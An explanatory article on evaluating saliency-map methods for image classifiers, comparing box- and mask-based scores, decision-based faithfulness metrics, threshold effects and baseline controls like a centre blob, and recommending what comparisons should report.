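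Every map explained the classifier's top prediction, using the same 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object masks. Six of the methods use gradients, two are versions of CAM, three cover parts of the image, and two trace attention. The attention methods ran only on ViT-B/16, so only the other eleven methods have scores on all eight classifiers.

### From 1.00 to about one half

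The benchmark scores the maps using the pointing game with boxes and the saliency ratio with masks. These are the results for Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and VarGrad, a variant of SmoothGrad that takes the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their average.

| Classifier | Grad-CAM, box | SmoothGrad, box | VarGrad, box | Grad-CAM, mask | SmoothGrad, mask | VarGrad, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
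| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
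| Random map | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Grad-CAM gets a perfect bounding-box score on three classifiers, but high scores are easy to get because the boxes cover 59% of the image on average. A randomly placed point should therefore hit the box about 59% of the time, and the measured rate was 61%. The boxes also tend to be central, so a compact map that peaks near the middle almost always scores a hit. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven methods score at least 0.92, which makes them hard to tell apart.

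The masks cover 18% of the image on average, less than a third of the boxes' area. Part of the difference may come from photographs with several objects. The benchmark draws one box around the whole mask, so a box around two dogs also contains everything between them.

The benchmark's second score counts all of the saliency instead of only the highest pixel, and it uses the mask instead of the box. In the imagined photograph, a dog covers 2,400 pixels of a 4,000-pixel box. Suppose a coarse map gives roughly equal values to 4,000 pixels, of which 2,000 lie on the dog, 1,000 on grass inside the box and 1,000 outside it. If the highest value is on the dog, the map scores a hit in the pointing game. Its saliency ratio is about 0.75 with the box and 0.50 with the mask.

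Grad-CAM's three perfect scores fall in the same way, to 0.51, 0.60 and 0.55. The benchmark doesn't report the saliency ratio with boxes, which is the intermediate step, so we can't tell how much of the fall comes from each change. Grad-CAM's low resolution probably causes some of it. On Swin-B and MaxViT-S, its maps have only 7 by 7 cells, each 32 pixels wide after enlargement, which is too coarse to follow an outline.

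The benchmark scored only six of the thirteen methods with masks, and none scored above 0.60. It left out the three methods that cover parts of the image, because they are slow. It also left out integrated gradients and three others.

### What happens to the order

*Does Explainability Transfer?* concludes that Grad-CAM's dominance was largely due to the box score, because VarGrad ties with it or beats it on five of the eight classifiers when masks are used. But VarGrad already did so on four with boxes. The only one that masks add is MobileViT-v2, where Grad-CAM's lead of 0.10 becomes a tie. Averaged over all eight classifiers, Grad-CAM's small lead with boxes (0.88 to 0.84) becomes a near tie with masks, where VarGrad scores 0.50 and Grad-CAM 0.49.

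The reversal between SmoothGrad and VarGrad is clearer. SmoothGrad beats VarGrad on six classifiers with boxes and on none with masks. VarGrad's maps are more concentrated, scoring between 0.58 and 0.78 on a scale where higher means more concentrated, while SmoothGrad's score between 0.27 and 0.41. SmoothGrad's peak usually falls inside the box, but the low values it spreads over the background count against it when the score includes all the saliency.

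The largest change is for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, on ViT-B/16. It comes last of the thirteen methods in the pointing game, scoring 0.49, which is worse than a random point. With masks it scores 0.44, which is more than twice the random level and second among the six methods tested. Its peak is often off the object even though much of its saliency lies on it.

Many of the smaller differences between methods may not be meaningful. The benchmark ranked the eleven methods by their pointing game results on each classifier and tested whether their average ranks differed. SmoothGrad had the best average rank, 2.94, but the test could distinguish it only from methods ranked at least 5.34 places worse on average. Only the plain gradient and gradient-times-input, which multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, were that far behind.

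### The same method on another classifier

The benchmark ranked the methods on each classifier by their pointing game results, then computed the rank correlation between every pair of classifiers. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The average was 0.35, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.48, so a ranking on one classifier only weakly predicts the ranking on another.

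The correlation between the rankings on ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was only 0.17. A less saturated score doesn't bring the rankings closer, since for the six methods scored with both boxes and masks, the correlation between these two classifiers is about −0.09 with either. Saturation was a possible cause because differences of a point or two decide many of the places on ResNet-50.

Grad-CAM's results account for much of the mismatch. It ties for first place on ResNet-50 and comes last on EfficientViT-B2, where its pointing score of 0.55 is below that of a random point. EfficientViT uses linear attention, which needs less computation than standard attention but still lets every location draw on the whole image. *Does Explainability Transfer?* suggests that linear attention spreads information so evenly over the last feature map that Grad-CAM's peak no longer falls on the object. In a check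 on 20 photographs, the values in EfficientViT's feature map varied across locations about half as much, relative to their average, as those in Swin-B's.

A low score could also mean that EfficientViT-B2 uses the background, in which case Grad-CAM would be right. This is less likely given that, on the same classifier, occlusion peaks inside the box 88% of the time and integrated gradients 90%. The seven transformers also differ in size, from roughly 9 million to 88 million parameters, so the type of attention may not explain every difference between them.

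### Two decision-based scores that settle little

The benchmark also includes two scores based on the classifier's output. Faithfulness correlation hides 224 random pixels, about 0.4% of the photograph, and records how much the output drops. It repeats this twenty times, then correlates the drops with the total saliency of the hidden pixels. If a map is faithful, hiding pixels with more saliency should cause larger drops.

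The averages all lie between −0.072 and 0.085, so this score shows almost no relationship for any method. Scores for individual photographs have a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25, about the same as the 0.23 expected by chance for a correlation computed from twenty unrelated pairs. Averaging over 1,000 photographs should remove most of this noise, so some differences between methods on a single classifier may be real. But the methods rank differently from one classifier to the next, and a test found no consistent order (p = 0.57).

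The faithfulness estimate hides pixels in batches of 448 and separates the methods somewhat better. On MaxViT-S, it disagrees completely with the mask:

| Method on MaxViT-S | Pointing game, box | Saliency ratio, mask | Faithfulness estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.00 | 0.60 | −0.093 |
| Plain gradient | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.307 |

The best method for MaxViT-S depends on whether methods are ranked by mask score or by faithfulness estimate. Grad-CAM has the best mask score in the benchmark, but its faithfulness estimate is negative. The plain gradient has the highest faithfulness estimate of any method on any classifier and the worst mask score of the six methods on MaxViT-S.

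That is weak evidence that the plain gradient is the more faithful method. Grad-CAM ranks first on the faithfulness estimate for ResNet-50, at 0.229, and the differences between methods across all eight classifiers are not quite statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055).

### Varying the annotation, the metric and the threshold

Karagoz and colleagues varied the scoring procedure. They compared Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, the plain gradient and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's coarse map by the finer map of guided backprop. They used pictures of simple shapes, three-dimensional versions of them, brain scans from BRISC 2025, and chest CT scans.

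They compared each map with a mask, an outline, a box and a small disc at a central point. The four metrics were IoU, the pointing game, the saliency ratio and the Hausdorff distance, which measures how far apart two regions lie. Each metric has one version for continuous maps and another for maps that keep only the highest 10% of pixels.

Because the metrics have different scales, they standardised each one. A method's standardised score is its distance from the average of the four methods, divided by their standard deviation. These are the averages over the four metrics for the flat shapes, using the thresholded maps:

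| Method | Mask | Outline | Box | Point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.22 | −0.22 | **0.55** | 0.15 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | −0.10 | **0.97** | 0.23 | −0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | **0.78** | −0.04 | 0.23 | **0.64** |
| Plain gradient | −0.90 | −0.71 | −1.01 | −0.40 |

Three of the four methods rank first under at least one type of annotation, even though the maps, classifier and objects stay the same. Grad-CAM highlights broad patches, which suits the box, while Guided Grad-CAM emphasizes edges, which suits the outline.

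On the brain scans, Guided Grad-CAM ranks first under all four annotations when the maps are continuous, and Grad-CAM ranks first under all four when they are thresholded. With the mask, for example, thresholding raises Grad-CAM's score from 0.14 to 1.21 and lowers Guided Grad-CAM's from 1.23 to 0.29.

An invented example shows how a threshold can do this. A scan has 10,000 pixels, and a tumour covers 400 of them. The first map gives a value of 1 to 500 pixels, including the whole tumour, and 0.3 to 5,000 pixels around them. The second gives a value of 1 to 200 pixels in the tumour and 400 scattered elsewhere, and 0 to the rest. Their saliency ratios are 400 / 2,000 = 0.20 and 200 / 600 = 0.33, so the second map ranks higher.

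If only the highest 1,000 pixels count, the first map loses most of its faint surroundings and its ratio rises to 0.40. The second map has only 600 marked pixels, so its top 1,000 include 400 with a value of zero, and its ratio falls to about 0.21.

Thresholding changes the leading method in 9 of the 16 combinations of four datasets and four annotations. In the most extreme case, integrated gradients drops from first place (0.77) to last (−0.92) on the three-dimensional shapes scored with boxes. The threshold isn't the only cause, because Karagoz and colleagues also use different formulas for the continuous and thresholded versions of some metrics. Their Hausdorff distance, for instance, is measured in one direction for continuous maps and in both directions for thresholded ones.

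The ranking also depends on the metric. On the flat shapes with boxes and continuous maps, Grad-CAM's standardised IoU is 1.49, almost the highest value possible with four methods. In the pointing game it scores −0.09, well behind Guided Grad-CAM's 1.06.

The choice of dataset may affect the ranking most. The plain gradient comes last on the flat shapes under every annotation, with or without a threshold, but on the chest scans it comes first in seven of the eight combinations. Only 50 of those scans had annotations, and their statistical uncertainty is much larger than that of the other datasets.

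Karagoz and colleagues recommend choosing metrics that match a method's behaviour, such as overlap with a mask for methods that mark compact regions. This may be useful for studying one method, but scores from different metrics can't be used to rank methods against each other. They also recommend reporting how much a result changes with the threshold, which avoids this problem. In their tests of ten thresholds, the pointing game was the least sensitive metric, because the highest pixel remains at every threshold, and the Hausdorff distance was the most sensitive.

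### When decision-based scores contradict each other

Decision-based scores have had similar problems for years. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2020) tested several of them on a network trained on CIFAR-10. They compared four saliency methods and an edge detector, which outlines whatever is in the picture without using the network.

In the test that removed the most salient pixels first, the best method depended on what replaced the pixels. Gradient-times-input was best with the dataset's average colour, and SHAP, a method based on game theory, was best with random colours.

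They also removed the least salient pixels first. With a good map, the classifier's confidence should then stay almost unchanged until many pixels are gone. This reversed the ranking, and the edge detector was among the best. They suggest that edge-like maps give low saliency to large patches of plain colour, which the classifier can do without. A map can therefore do well on this test by giving plain areas low saliency, regardless of what the network uses.

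Tomsett and colleagues then borrowed a measure of reliability from psychological testing, where several raters assess the same people. They treated each picture as a rater that ranks the saliency methods, and computed Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means that every picture gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest alpha in the study was 0.48, partly because the edge detector consistently ranked low. Without the edge detector, the highest was 0.37, and random colours lowered that to 0.13.

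A low alpha means that the method with the best average may not give the best map for a particular picture, which matters to someone checking a single decision. It doesn't make the average ranking wrong, because the averages over 10,000 test pictures were very precise. The rankings could also vary between pictures because some methods work better on frogs and others on trucks.

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, applied the same reliability test to a different kind of score. They arrange four photographs in a square, two from the class being explained and two from other classes. One of their scores is the share of positive saliency that falls on the two photographs of the right class. The target always fills half of the picture and its position is random, so a map gains no advantage from large or central objects. But a map that highlights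 only a dog's face and one that highlights the whole dog both get a perfect score, so this score can't be used to choose between them.

### Different questions or faulty measurements

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) offer another explanation for the contradictions. They argue that faithfulness, the requirement that an explanation describe the model accurately, is incomplete because highlighting a set of features doesn't specify what is being claimed about the model. Different scores test different claims, so they can disagree even when each measures its own claim perfectly.

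They sort eight scores into three groups. In the first, the saliency values should predict how much the output changes. In the second, changing the marked features should change the output. In the third, the marked features should be enough to support the output, or changing the other features should make no difference. The last two groups include the ideas behind the smallest destroying region and the smallest sufficient region.

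Shanklin and colleagues prove that scores from different groups can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. The photograph of three seals gives a simple case. Suppose the probability of "seal" is 0.90, and two maps give these invented results:

| Marked region | Probability with only this region | Probability without this region |
|---|---|---|
| One seal's whole face | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| The eyes of all three seals | 0.30 | 0.20 |

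Keeping only the face lowers the probability by 0.05, while keeping only the eyes lowers it by 0.60, so the face is the better sufficient region. Removing the face lowers the probability by 0.02, while removing the eyes lowers it by 0.70, so the eyes are the better destroying region. Neither result is a measurement error, and the choice of score depends on what the map is meant to show.

This accounts for some of what Tomsett and colleagues found, but probably not all of it. Removing the most salient pixels tests a different claim from removing the least salient ones, so the two rankings need not agree. Filling in the removed pixels with average colours tests the same claim as filling them in with random colours, so a disagreement there looks more like a faulty measurement. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether disagreements caused by the choice of replacement reflect different claims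 or faulty measurement.

The scheme excludes scores based on boxes and masks because it requires a score to depend on the model's output, and comparing a saliency map with an annotation doesn't use that output. On this view, the pointing game and the saliency ratio don't measure faithfulness.

### Losing to a blob in the centre

A saliency map can score well for the wrong reasons, so researchers need to know how a map that ignores the classifier scores. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* tests fifteen saliency methods on detectors of AI-generated and AI-edited photographs and compares them with three such controls: random noise, a blob in the centre, and an edge map of the photograph.

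For 200 photographs that an AI tool had edited in one place, the audit compared the maps with masks of the area the tool was asked to change. The program also blurred the most salient parts in order and measured the average drop in the detector's raw output. The table shows the results for selected maps, and its last column compares this drop with the drop for a random map.

| Map | Pointing game | Pixel average precision | Extra drop compared with random |
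|---|---|---|---|
| Edge map | 0.650 | 0.380 | 0.015 |
| Centre blob | 0.560 | 0.462 | 0.037 |
| Occlusion | 0.605 | 0.256 | 0.176 |
| Region ensemble | 0.440 | 0.466 | 0.155 |
| Pool decomposition | 0.240 | 0.138 | 0.045 |

In the pointing game, the edge map beats every saliency method that could be scored on all the photographs. In pixel average precision, the centre blob is level with the best method, the audit's own region ensemble, which combines three maps. The same problem appeared as early as 2017, when a central rectangle beat several saliency methods on ImageNet.

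In the blurring test, by contrast, twelve of the fifteen methods do reliably better than random, but the edge map and the centre blob do not. Pool decomposition, which estimates each patch's contribution to the network's summary of the image, is one of the twelve, even though its overlap with the edited area is worse than that of random noise (0.170). So a map can overlap well with the annotation and still fail the test on the detector, or pass the test despite poor overlap.

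The centre blob's advantage depends on the size of the edit. On the 58 photographs with small edits, the region ensemble has a precision of 0.336 and the blob 0.290. On the 8 with very large edits, the blob has 0.925 and the ensemble 0.743, because a very large edit almost always includes the centre. An average over all sizes therefore depends on how many large edits the collection contains.

The blurring test also has limits. No method did better than random on an earlier version of the detector, which labelled 96 of 100 edited photographs as real. The test measures changes in the detector's output, so it reveals little if the output hardly responds to the edits. On that detector, replacing the blur with an average colour also turned the advantage of the audit's region-based methods into a disadvantage.

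Even the masks are imprecise. For pictures from one editing tool, typically 34.5% of the changed area lay outside the region the tool was asked to change. For the other two tools, the figure was about 1% or less. A map that correctly marks the extra changes loses points for them.

### What a comparison should report

A method's score needs to be compared with the scores of a random map and a centre blob, computed with the same code on the same photographs. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* accepts a method only if its advantage over the best such control is clearly above zero, judged by a confidence interval for the difference. An edge map is a useful third control, especially for scores that favour outlines.

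The results should also include the area each map marks, because a saliency ratio of 1 can come from one pixel or from the whole object. For thresholded maps, this area is the share of pixels kept. Comparing methods at the same area, such as the highest 10% of pixels, prevents one from ranking higher by marking less. The order may change with the area, so such a comparison should cover several areas.

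Readers need to know whether the annotation is a box or a mask, how much of the image it covers, and whether a box surrounds one object or all of them. They also need to know the threshold and how the researchers chose it. If they tuned it on annotated images, those images should be separate from the test images, as Choe and colleagues proposed in 2020.

Every ranking should include the classifier's name and the number of maps scored. In the audit of AI-image detectors, RISE has the highest pointing score, 0.800, but only 5 of its 200 maps had any positive values to score.

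Finally, a comparison should include at least one annotation-based score, which measures whether the map finds the object, and at least one decision-based score. It should state what the decision-based score tests, such as whether the marked region is sufficient or whether removing it destroys the classification. The result of that test should hold for more than one way of replacing the missing pixels. Tomsett and colleagues also advise against relying on a single measure.

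*Does Explainability Transfer?* meets many of these requirements. For Grad-CAM on MaxViT-S, it gives the classifier, both annotations, their random levels and two decision-based scores. It doesn't give the result for a blob in the centre, so a reader can't tell how much of the 0.60 a map could get without using any information from the classifier.
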